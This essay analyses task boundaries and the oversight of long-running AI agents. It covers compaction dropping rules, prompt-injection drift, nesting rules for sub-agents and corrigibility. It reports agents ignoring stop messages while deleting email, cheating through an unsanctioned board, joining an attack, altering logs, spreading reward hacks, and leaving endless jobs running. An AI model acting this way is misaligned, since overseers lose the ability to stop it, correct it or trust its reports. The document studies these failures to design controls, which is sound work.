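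Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. In its investigation of those incidents, Anthropic used the word "recklessness" for a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. It also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The two faults call for different remedies, because a reckless agent knows roughly what environment it is in and goes too far, while an agent that believes it is in a simulation may do damage even if it respects every limit it thinks applies.

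Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. That works for both faults, but a firm whose agent needs the internet to do its job can hardly do the same.

### When an instruction drops out of memory

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history approaches that limit, the harness usually replaces the older part with a short summary, a step called compaction. If the summary records the state of the work but omits a standing rule, the agent continues toward the same goal without that rule.

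*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how much this matters. Each test gave an agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. Seven models each went through nine such tests three times. No model broke the rule while it was still in context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. When given no rule at all, they took the same action in 47% of runs, so compaction undid well over half of the rule's effect.

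In a check on five of the models, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Some of these runs included text planted to get the rule dropped. How often agents break rules also depends heavily on which model writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the company-specific rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A principal who tests only the model doing the work could therefore miss the problem.

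Violations of the five company-specific rules, which included a spending limit and a rule about where to send reports, rose by an average of 50 percentage points, compared with only six for the four general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models have learned to follow the general rules in training and don't need a reminder. "Keep the website up during business hours" is a company-specific rule. No model could guess it, and it may not come up until the final switch, many hours after the agent last saw it.

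The location of the rule made the largest practical difference. In a smaller test, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. It raised the violation rate by 50 points when a user had typed the rule into the conversation, and by 45 when the rule was an entry in the agent's memory. Copying the rule back in after every compaction also brought violations to zero and added about 47 tokens. Chen deliberately used very short summaries and requests that invited a violation, so the 30% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. The effect was much smaller with longer summaries.

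In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. In the same conversation she told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox (TechBriefly, 2026). Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction in the process and began deleting emails.

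Yue used her phone to tell the agent to stop. Willison's record shows that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and a third message, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. She had to run to the computer that hosted it. TechBriefly puts the loss at more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly attempted deletions.

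Given Chen's results, compaction is a plausible explanation for how this began, but it can't explain why the agent ignored the later stop messages, which withdrew any permission the agent was acting on. Yue was unsure of the full explanation herself. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something. If the agent had had read-only access to the mailbox until she approved the list, she wouldn't have lost any email, even if the agent lost the instruction and ignored the stop messages.

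### When outside text redirects the agent

An agent reads a lot of text that its principal didn't write, and instructions hidden in a document or web page can make it depart from what its user asked. *Get my drift? (2024)*, an early study of the problem, calls this "task drift." The study compares the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, before and after it reads the outside material. A simple linear classifier used the difference to detect drift almost perfectly, even on kinds of attack that were not in its training data.

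This is an impressive result, but it addresses a narrower problem than drift over 40 hours. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a model usually lacks. It also requires a specific moment of change, so that the model's state before and after can be compared. If an agent widens its search a little each hour, no single document caused the change. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that goal drift is hard to catch because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. Earlier supervising agents mostly detected faults without correcting them, or corrected only easy ones such as errors and repeated actions. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning to train a separate steering agent that detects and corrects drift during the task.

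Outside text can also redirect an agent without containing an attack. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a series of 12 programming requests and one standing instruction. In one setting, the instruction was to make a payment service faster by skipping a repeated security check. The code contained comments, apparently from coworkers, in favor of keeping the check. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth request it was violating the instruction in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely violated it in that setting.

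Across three such conflicts, agents generally gave up instructions that weakened security or privacy more readily than instructions that protected them. Grok was an exception and drifted away from privacy. Whether to skip a security check was the principal's decision, even if one sympathises with an agent that refuses. The same readiness to give up instructions would let anyone who can edit the code override the principal by inventing a security concern. A good employee who found a comment saying that auditors had banned the practice would stop and ask. The experiment gave no credit for this, because it counted a refused request as neither obedience nor a violation.

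The gradual rise also limits what a trial period can show. GPT-5 mini would have passed a test that covered only the first one or two requests, much as Yue's agent passed weeks of tests on a small inbox.

### Which changes need approval

Soto proposes requiring fresh authorisation from outside the agent at material transitions between tasks. The surrounding system decides whether a new action is permitted, so the agent doesn't authorise its own actions in order to finish the task.

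The obvious objection to requiring approval for every change of plan is that useful work consists largely of such changes. If every difficulty in the migration could be foreseen, a script would do. An agent that changes its plan 40 times and waits 20 minutes for approval each time loses more than 13 hours, so a 40-hour job no longer fits into 48 hours. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* quotes Andor Kesselman, who co-chairs the foundation's working group on trusted agents, imagining a job that consists of "just clicking approve, approve, approve". Someone in that job soon stops reading the requests, or the firm tires of the interruptions and widens the agent's permissions until no requests are needed.

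The objection is right about most changes, so Soto's proposal depends heavily on what counts as "material." Under AI Engineer's guidance on agent engineering, which is a reasonable starting point, an agent should ask when the answer would change the target or the acceptable action, but need not reopen the delegation for an incidental choice within a defined task. Replacing one copying program with another is incidental, but reading the staff's email is not, even though it serves the same migration.

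Cost matters as well. As with extra checks on the copied data, asking is worthwhile when it costs less than the expected loss it could prevent. If a question costs the firm $50 in delay and attention, some invented figures for the migration might look like this:

| Change of plan | Chance of objection | Loss if the firm objects | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use another copying program | 1% | $500 | $5 | No |
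| Search staff email for the password | 50% | $5,000 | $2,500 | Yes |
| Delete a storage volume that seems to hold only test data | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | Yes |

In the last row, the agent is 99% sure that the deletion is harmless and should still ask. But the calculation is only as good as its estimates, and an agent like the one at PocketOS might have put the chance of a mistake at one in a billion. This is a good reason to let the harness apply fixed rules in cases where a mistake would do serious damage. Software doesn't have to judge the agent's intentions to recognise a deletion, a server outside the original request, a password that nobody issued for this task, or an attempt to get in another way after access was refused.

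Fixed rules won't catch every change of task. The agent that starts merging duplicate customers uses only the access it already has, and its requests to the server look normal. To notice that the purpose has changed, a person or another model has to compare the agent's recent work with the last version of the task that somebody approved. An agent can move in small steps from searching the supplied notes to searching configuration files and then a shared mailbox, so a reviewer who compares each hour only with the one before may never find a change large enough to question.

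Finally, the agent needs someone to ask and something to do while it waits. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* observes that a person who loses authority halfway through a task stops, but an autonomous agent with no way to escalate does not. At hour 12, the migration agent could have reported the missing password, copied everything except the invoice archive, and left the archive until somebody answered. If nobody had answered by hour 48, the migration would have been incomplete, but the firm would have had an accurate explanation of what was missing, and the agent would not have read employees' email.

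## Subtasks, sub-agents and work that outlives its parent

The migration agent may start one sub-agent to copy the customer records, another to catch orders that arrive during copying, and a third to check the results. The agent that starts a sub-agent is called its parent, and the sub-agent is called a child. Each child has a smaller task with its own permissions, limits and end, all of which must fit inside the boundary the firm set for the migration.

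### Four rules for nesting

The boundary of the larger task holds if every handover follows four rules:

1. A child's permissions lie within its parent's.
2. A child's deadline is no later than its parent's.
3. The budgets of all the children add up to no more than the parent has left.
4. A parent is not finished while any of its children is still running.

Without the first rule, an agent that isn't allowed to delete records could start a sub-agent that is. The second rule is needed because the parent's authority ends at hour 48, so a child still working at hour 50 would be acting for an agent with no permission left to pass on. In practice, the child's deadline should be some hours before hour 48, so that the parent has time to check the work.

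Money needs a different rule from permissions because spending uses it up. Three sub-agents can all have permission to read the same customer record, but they can't all spend the same $100. The fourth rule prevents a false report of completion. If the parent reports the migration finished while a child is still copying, the firm may switch off the server the child is using.

If P stands for permissions, D for the deadline, B for the budget and S for what the parent has already spent, the first three rules are

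P(child) ⊆ P(parent), D(child) ≤ D(parent), and the sum of B(child) over all children ≤ B(parent) − S(parent).

The harness can check each handover by comparing only the child with its parent. If every handover passes, even a great-grandchild stays within what the firm permitted, and the agents together spend at most $500. But one faulty handover removes the guarantee for every agent below it. AWS's *Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* warns that a parent that starts child agents without passing on its remaining budget breaks the cost ceiling at the first delegation.

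AWS suggests passing the remaining time and budget to the child as workflow parameters or including them in its system prompt. Parameters are safer, provided the harness tracks the child's usage and stops it at the limit, because the child may not follow a limit that is only written in its prompt.

### Where the fourth rule comes from

Programmers had a similar problem long before they had AI agents. In most languages, code that starts a background activity carries on without waiting for it to finish, so the activity can outlive the code that started it. The rule that a child activity must end before its parent is called structured concurrency. *Structured concurrency & Go* credits the name to the programmer Martin Sustrik.

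*Notes on structured concurrency* (Smith, 2018) makes the best-known argument for the rule. It compares background activities with "goto", an old command that let a program jump to any other point in its code. In the late 1960s the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that goto made it impossible to understand one part of a program without keeping the rest in mind. Smith thinks background activities have the same effect. A function can return its result and look finished while something it started is still running, and a programmer can find out only by reading all the code the function uses.

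Smith's remedy, in a software library called Trio, is the "nursery". A parent must open a nursery before starting any children, and can't move past the end of the nursery until every child has finished. The program can then safely close a file, because no child is still writing to it. For the same reason, a firm that knows every sub-agent has ended can change the old server's password without interrupting anything.

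Errors are also less likely to go unnoticed. In many systems, a background activity that crashes leaves at most a message that nobody sees. Trio passes the error to the parent, after cancelling the other children in the nursery and waiting for them to clean up. Cancelling them would be too drastic for the migration, since a problem with the invoice archive is no reason to stop copying customers. Smith allows for this with a variant in which a supervisor restarts the failed child.

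A function that has a good reason to leave something running after it returns can do so if its caller gives it access to a nursery that stays open longer. The activity must end before that nursery closes. A caller can pass on only a nursery it can use itself, much as a parent agent can pass on only the permissions it has.

Under the fourth rule, a child that never ends would keep its parent waiting forever. The second rule deals with this by giving every child a deadline. Neither rule helps with activities the harness has no record of. Trio can wait for everything that starts in a nursery, but an agent with access to a command line can start a program, or schedule one to run later, without registering it with the harness.

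### The job that ran every night

Suppose the main agent has spent $40 on planning when it starts its three sub-agents. It has $460 left, hands out $360 and keeps $100 for the final switch. At hour 40 everyone reports that the work is done, and the accounts look like this:

| Agent | Budget | Spent by hour 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent, including planning | $140 | $110 |
| Copying customer records | $180 | $165 |
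| Catching new orders | $100 | $75 |
| Checking the copy | $80 | $70 |
| Total | $500 | $420 |

The sub-agent responsible for new orders rented a small machine and scheduled a job on it. At two o'clock every night, the job copies the old server's orders to the new one. The sub-agent tested the job, saw that it worked and reported success, but nobody set a date for the job to stop.

The machine costs $8 a night. After ten nights the migration has cost exactly $500, and on the eleventh it goes over budget, although every agent stopped more than a week earlier with money left. If the firm keeps the old server for 30 days, the job adds $240. More seriously, if staff correct an order on the new server during the day, the job may overwrite the correction at night with the old version.

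The job didn't violate any permissions, because the sub-agent was allowed to read the old server and write to the new one. It ran past the deadline at hour 48 because only the sub-agent had a timer, and the sub-agent had already stopped. The fourth rule would have caught the job only if "child" covered everything the sub-agent had started, including scheduled jobs and rented machines. A sub-agent should therefore have to list everything it started when it reports, and the parent should check the list against the bills and server records, since the sub-agent may have left something out.

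The firm may want the nightly job to continue, perhaps because one branch office will keep using the old server until the end of the month. The job then needs its own owner, budget and end date, and the firm has to agree to them. As with Smith's longer-lasting nursery, the job may outlast the sub-agent that created it, but only within an arrangement that somebody has deliberately kept open.

### How many sub-agents a task can have

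Limiting what each sub-agent may do doesn't limit how many there are. Suppose every agent may start five children, down to a depth of four. The number of sub-agents is then

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780.

Allowing one more level would add 3,125. All 780 could have read-only access, which satisfies the first rule, and still bring down the old server by reading from it at the same time. A deadline doesn't help much because they can all run in parallel.

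A shared budget does limit the number. If running a sub-agent costs at least $2, the $460 that remains after planning pays for at most 230 of them, however the agents arrange themselves. If every agent pays $2 for its own running and divides the rest equally among five children, the money runs out sooner:

| Level | Number of sub-agents | Budget of each | Left for each one's children |
|---|---|---|---|
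| 1 | 5 | $92.00 | $90.00 |
| 2 | 25 | $18.00 | $16.00 |
| 3 | 125 | $3.20 | $1.20 |

The sub-agents at the third level can't afford a child, so the total is 155.

This works only if the parent divides its budget. If the harness copies the $500 limit to each new agent, the main agent and its 780 descendants could spend $390,500 in total without any one of them breaking its limit. The number of agents a budget allows also depends on their price. At one cent per sub-agent, $460 pays for 46,000, so it's safer to pass down a limit on the number of agents as well as a sum of money. A main agent allowed 20 descendants in total can give five of them to one child and two to another, and the harness can check this division the same way it checks the dollars.

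### Within bounds one by one

Suppose each of three copying sub-agents may use up to 40% of the old server's capacity. Each stays within its limit, but together they need 120%, and the website goes down. As with the budget, the solution is to divide the total among the sub-agents. Limits on downtime, emails to customers and server load can all be divided this way.

Other limits can't be divided. Suppose one sub-agent may make the old database read-only while it copies, and another may send the website back to the old server if the new one fails a check. Both actions are sensible and permitted, but if they happen in the same ten minutes, customers can look at the shop but can't order anything. Giving either sub-agent a smaller allowance wouldn't prevent this, because the harm comes from the combination. If every sub-agent's permissions lie within the parent's, their combined permissions do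 too, but the sub-agents can still cause harm by using them at the same time.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions between controllers even when every component works as designed, so checking each component can't replace checking the whole system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that a population of agents may acquire collective abilities that no principal approved. For the migration, the firm could allow only the main agent to change where the website's traffic goes or whether a database accepts orders. Sub-agents would then have to ask the main agent for these changes, so it would see both requests.

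This takes time, makes the main agent a bottleneck, and doesn't help if the main agent misses the conflict. But the firm can name the few shared things that several sub-agents could disturb, which is much easier than listing every bad combination of actions.

### A suspended parent with a working child

An agent might also start a child precisely because the child will carry on after the agent stops. Soares illustrates this loophole with the broom and the cauldron. Suppose Mickey adds a suspend button and changes the scoring, so that the broom scores by filling the cauldron when the button is off and by being suspended when it is on. A broom that isn't quite certain whether Mickey has pressed the button can hedge by building a second broom, giving it the bucket and then suspending itself. The first broom is then technically suspended, but the second still fills the cauldron.

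The fourth rule rules this out, since a parent with a running child has not stopped. But a highly capable agent might have reasons to get around the rule. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether an agent's goal could be designed to give it no such reasons. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. One of their conditions for a good solution is that the goal must give the agent an incentive to create other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.

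They tested a method called utility indifference against this condition. Let U_N be the value of the agent's normal work and U_S the value of shutting down properly. The agent maximises U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f if somebody does. The term f is an adjustment that makes both cases equally valuable in expectation, so that the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a press:

f = E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if somebody presses].

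The agent calculates f separately for each action it could take first, and this is where the method fails. Suppose the agent is about to create a sub-agent, and making it obey the button takes a little extra work:

| | Sub-agent that obeys | Sub-agent that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown, if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Adjustment f | 99 | 1,000,100 |
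| Shutdown plus adjustment | 99 | 100 |

The disobedient sub-agent makes a proper shutdown impossible, which lowers the agent's utility by a million, but the adjustment adds the million back. The agent therefore prefers the disobedient sub-agent whether or not anybody presses the button, however small the saving and however large the damage. Soares and colleagues prove this. Their example is an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery and won't accept even slight inconvenience to make the machines stop on command.

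Soares and colleagues reject the obvious fix, a penalty for creating agents without a shutdown button, because the agent would still have a reason to look for something the penalty didn't quite cover. They also point out that nobody has said how many resources an agent should devote to keeping its creations obedient. If there is no limit, the agent may use up its resources repeatedly checking that it can still be shut down, which brings back the problem of endless checks.

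It is also unclear what "shut down" should mean for half-finished work. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has started to construct a building. Dropping the controls of a crane could injure someone, but dismantling the unfinished building would keep parts of the agent active for days. The migration has the same problem during the final switch, when an immediate stop could leave the website connected to neither database. In ordinary programs that use Trio, a cancelled child may finish cleaning up while the parent waits for it. With an agent, somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as cleaning up and how long it may last, because otherwise the agent could continue its task under the label of cleanup.

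The 2015 paper found no solution. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to make a goal corrigible. When an agent accepts a correction, it receives the reward it predicts it would get if it could refuse without penalty, so it has nothing to gain by refusing. According to the paper, the method can be extended to any new agents that a corrigible agent creates, and to the agents those create in turn. The evidence that agents can learn such goals comes from two experiments in gridworlds, where an agent moves around a small board of squares. Gridworlds are much simpler than the environment of a sub-agent with a rented machine and a password.

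The sub-agent set up the nightly job because that was a convenient way to catch the orders, and nothing suggests it was trying to guard against being switched off. The results on corrigibility matter more for future systems that deliberately plan around being stopped. But a firm trying to end the migration has the same difficulty whether or not the agent planned for this, because stopping the agent doesn't stop everything it started.

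### What agents have left running

The best direct evidence on work that outlives its request comes from *Agents of Chaos* by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026). They gave agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. In one case study, a person who did not own the agents tried four times to get them into an endless loop.

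The researcher first asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. This attempt failed because Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped. The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of each check to a file and watch whether that file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Both scripts were endless loops. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly answered that the processes would waste resources and be hard to stop later. But it didn't stop the two it had already started, and it offered to build a larger version.

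In the third attempt, an agent named Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself, but corrected the mistake after about six minutes. In the fourth, Ash and Flux were instructed to answer each other's messages, always with a follow-up question. They were still exchanging messages at least nine days later. By then they had moved on to designing a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux had scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

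These requests were partly to blame. "Always answer with a question" has no end point, and watching a file is a maintenance goal, so an agent that keeps doing either is following its instructions. The message "Setup Complete!" was true only of the setup, since the monitoring continued. But the agents didn't ask when the monitoring should end or mention that it wouldn't. Shapira and colleagues say the agents turned short conversational tasks into permanent changes to the owner's server.

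A token budget might not have caught the nine-day conversation quickly, because the conversation used only about 60,000 tokens in total. An expiry date would have ended it on the first evening.

The agents seldom used their scheduling tools to pursue goals on their own initiative, even when their owners told them to act autonomously. Scheduled jobs were unreliable for part of the study. The leftover work came from the agents' handling of ordinary requests, and a more reliable scheduler would presumably have left more of it. The study covered two models and a handful of agents, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

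For a broader count, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 records of work by groups of agents, built with seven different frameworks. Four of their 14 categories concern the task and its end:

| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| Not recognising that the work is complete | 12.4% |
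| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| Ending too early | 6.2% |

Agents in these groups failed to notice the end of a task about twice as often as they stopped before it. The percentages are shares of the failures found, so they don't measure how often runs went wrong. The models date from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, and newer ones may fail in different proportions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* uses the same data to suggest three places for a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handovers between agents, and the test of their joint result. In the migration, the handover check would happen when the sub-agent says the orders are taken care of and the main agent asks what is still running.

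### Agents that learn from each other

The nesting rules assume that every agent has one parent and takes its instructions from it. Agents can also influence each other outside that relationship. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test began communicating through an unsanctioned message board, although each was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, an isolated test environment. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, investigated with data from OpenAI. According to a summary by the co-author Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

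None of these agents was another's parent, so a check on handovers from parent to child would have missed what they passed to each other. One agent passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information about the scoring for the rest. Limiting each agent's spending or running time doesn't contain a group that can share results like this. The isolation between sandboxes failed, and only someone looking across all of them could have seen what the agents were doing together.

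The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. The agents on the board were therefore not a fair sample, so what they did is weak evidence that the board corrupted agents that would otherwise have behaved well.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by controlling which agents see a cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments of this kind, with about 20,000 agents. In the first, agents worked on problems graded by automatic tests, some of which were faulty or contradicted each other. One group saw only the problem. The others also saw a cheat that worked, presented as anonymous text, a teammate's accepted submission or an accepted submission with a higher score. In later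 experiments, teams worked in rounds and the harness wrote a shared record of which submissions had passed.

Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the teammate's cheat as rejected did little to prevent this, and agents kept cheating when given new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The first 14 experiments used a single model, but a later one repeated the test with other models.

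Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, got a very different result. He planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat or removed it. If the runs were independent, the true rate of copying in that setup is probably below 1.5%. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work rather than through the code itself. His conclusion fits the difference between the two setups, since his agents encountered the cheat as old code and Vaid's encountered it as a colleague's successful result. It fits less well with Vaid's finding that rejection hardly helped. Seeing the cheat as a teammate's attempt at the same problem may matter more than whether it was accepted, but neither source settles this.

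A Google DeepMind case also involved a shared record, like Vaid's. The Next Web reports in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* that a group of agents was proving theorems on a platform that added every accepted proof to a common library. One agent found a way to make the checking program accept a proof that proved nothing. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs while browsing the library for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

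In the migration, suppose the sub-agent that checks the copy discovers that it can pass the record-count check by leaving out one awkward table, and writes this in the notes it shares with the others. The nesting rules permit this, because the others may read the notes and the notes grant no new access. The other sub-agents can then exploit the same weak completion criterion, so a problem that would have occurred once can spoil every part of the work. The firm could keep sub-agents from reading each other's notes, but then each would have to discover for itself that the old server drops its connection every six hours. Having the main agent or an auditor read the notes before they are shared would keep most of the benefit but add some delay.

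### Tracing an action back to the firm

When something goes wrong, the firm has to find out which agent did it and on whose instructions. Suppose the old server's log shows that the account "migration" exported the staff salaries at hour 22. If the main agent and its three sub-agents all used that account, the log doesn't show which of them exported the salaries, or whether the main agent asked for it.

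A delegation chain would record this. The firm gives the main agent a digitally signed statement of its permissions and deadline. When the main agent starts a child, it signs a narrower statement for the child and attaches the one from the firm. The child shows the whole chain to the old server, which checks that every signature is genuine and that no link allows more than the one before. The server can enforce the first two nesting rules this way without contacting the firm, and its log will show the full chain for every action.

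The alternative is a central register that the server checks each time. This is slower, and all work stops if the register fails, but the firm can withdraw a sub-agent's permission by changing one entry. A signed statement stays valid until it expires unless the firm can tell every server to refuse it, though short expiry times make this less of a drawback.

Budgets need a central record. A sub-agent with a signed limit of $100 could spend $100 at one hosting company and another $100 at a second, because each company sees only its own bill. The number of sub-agents needs a central record too, because a chain shows an agent's ancestors but not how many siblings it has.

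A chain also cannot show that an action was a good idea. If the main agent's permissions were broad enough to cover the salaries, every delegation in the chain may have been authorized. Nor does a chain record how agents influence each other without delegating, as on the message board. The records must also be kept where the agents cannot alter them. Greenblatt reports that agents in the July incident altered some of the logs they could access, although the investigators did not see them successfully change the source of the transcripts given to the investigators.

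Common standards for all this are still at an early stage. Shapira and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents in February 2026, with identity and authorisation among its priorities. In August, Reid and colleagues still counted agent identity standards as a gap, and said other controls depend on them. They distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A firm whose sub-agents all run on its own harness can give each one a separate account without waiting for a standard. If a sub-agent hires another company's agent to convert the invoices, the firm can refuse to pay and block that agent from its servers, but it can't inspect the agent, count its sub-agents or switch it off.

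Separate accounts with an expiry date would also have limited the nightly job. From hour 48, the password stored in the job would have stopped working on the old server, so the job couldn't have overwritten anybody's corrections. The rented machine would still have cost $8 a night, because the rental company charges for it whether or not the job succeeds. To stop that cost too, the firm would have to pay for such machines from an account that closes when the migration ends.

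## Does oversight depend on task boundaries?

When the firm discovers on Monday that the permissions are missing, its managers will want to know what the agent's instructions were, whether it did anything else, and who should have noticed. A clear task boundary makes these questions easier to answer. But people oversee plenty of work that has no clear boundary, so oversight may not depend on one.

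The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A principal gives permission for a purpose, so nobody can tell what an agent may do without knowing the purpose.
2. A monitor, whether a person or a program, can recognise a deviation only by comparing the agent's conduct with some reference.
3. Holding someone responsible requires knowing who asked for what, and which acts the agent did in carrying out the request.
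4. Task boundaries supply the purpose, the reference and the link between requests and acts.

The argument that vague task boundaries weaken oversight holds only if nothing else can supply the purpose or reference that a clear boundary provides. A job description, a law or a list of forbidden commands might do so, and most objections to the argument propose such a substitute.

### Rules on single actions

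A rule such as "never delete anything without approval" applies whatever the agent is working on. Some effective controls are even cruder. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, which did not require knowing where any agent's task ended.

Such rules need not interrupt much work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls from customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If a person had to approve every irreversible action, the agents would have paused about once every 125 calls.

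But many actions are harmless or harmful depending on their purpose. The firm's migration looks like a theft when seen one command at a time. An agent logs in to a server, reads every customer record and copies them all to a machine rented yesterday. A rule against exporting customer records would stop the migration, but without one, a thief's agent could copy the same records to its own machine. The firm can write a rule that names the permitted destination, but then the rule contains part of the task's boundary.

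A person who is asked to approve each action still needs to know its purpose to judge it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so we can't tell from the approval rate how many approvals were mistakes. Rules on single actions work best for the few actions that are dangerous in almost any task.

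### Open-ended roles

Database administrators and chief executives have no completion criterion. Their employers oversee them with budgets, audits, annual accounts and duties that apply whatever they are working on. A monitor could judge an agent by similar standards. It could also compare the agent with its own past behavior, and raise an alarm when an agent that normally reads 200 records an hour reads 10,000. This comparison needs no description of a task, but it would cause a false alarm on the first day of the migration and would miss an agent that had always read too much.

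The comparison with employees assumes a human pace of work. An employee with an annual review might work 1,800 hours between reviews. An agent that runs around the clock at five times human speed does the same amount of work in 15 days. A review every two weeks is still manageable, and a fixed interval can partly substitute for the end of a task.

Designers of open-ended agents still tend to divide the work into pieces. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that such an agent sleeps most of the time. An event, such as a timer or a message from another program, wakes it. It completes a task, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep.

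The record of each run is short enough to review, but it doesn't give the reviewer a standard for judging the agent's decisions. If the agent starts a run at 3 a.m., finds a disk nearly full and decides to leave it until morning, the log may be complete and accurate, but the reviewer still needs to know what the agent's role requires to judge whether waiting was right. The agent also carries saved information from one run to the next, so a mistake in its notes can affect every later run.

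The second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. A monitor needs a reference, but a role can provide one if its standards are written down. For example, "Keep the database fast" would be a usable reference if it included a limit on query times, even without an end date.

### Harm that adds up across tasks

Suppose the firm gives its agent 40 small maintenance jobs in a month, and allows each to take the website offline for up to ten minutes. The agent can respect every limit and still take the site down for a total of 400 minutes, nearly seven hours. A monitor that checks each job only against its own limit would find nothing wrong. It's also hard to hold anyone responsible for the total, because each manager who ordered a job approved a reasonable ten-minute outage.

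This is a good objection to relying on task boundaries alone, because the obvious remedy, a monthly cap on downtime, isn't a task boundary. But the firm will also want to know what caused the 400 minutes of downtime. It can trace them only if the log links each outage to a job and each job to a manager. It may then find that one department ordered 30 of the 40 jobs.

When Anthropic studied its customers' agents, it had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions, so it had to analyse each action in isolation and could not reconstruct how actions combined over time. An overseer with only this kind of data can't tell whether a thousand calls belong to one long job or a thousand short ones.

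### When "finished" is misleading

A different objection applies to the fourth premise, which is that a formal end can make people less careful. The nightly job left over from the migration could overwrite staff's corrections partly because everyone thought the work was over. If nobody had declared the migration finished, somebody might have kept checking. A monitor that covered only open tasks would also have stopped at hour 40, just as the trouble began.

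Or perhaps nobody would have looked. A formal end is also a natural time to list what is still running, close accounts and have a named person accept the result. The firm can do all of that and still watch the servers for another month. It is a mistake to treat the status "finished" as evidence about the server, because it records somebody's decision.

Zhu and Cai propose a heuristic called justified delegation, under which a principal should widen an agent's scope of action only where there is evidence for five things: provenance, bounded authority, failure detection, safe recovery and calibrated human control. A precise task boundary helps mainly with bounded authority. Even if an agent has an exact list of permitted actions and a firm deadline, its principal might still have no way to notice a failure or recover from it.

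### Human input at every decision

Somebody also has to draw the boundaries and judge the results. In an exchange with Yudkowsky under Arbital's page on task-directed systems, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system that takes its objectives from people needs them for "every medium- or long-term decision", which would soon become impractical. The burden could grow exponentially, because people may need AI systems to help them decide, and those systems need human decisions too. If each question requires asking other systems three more, four rounds bring the total to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions.

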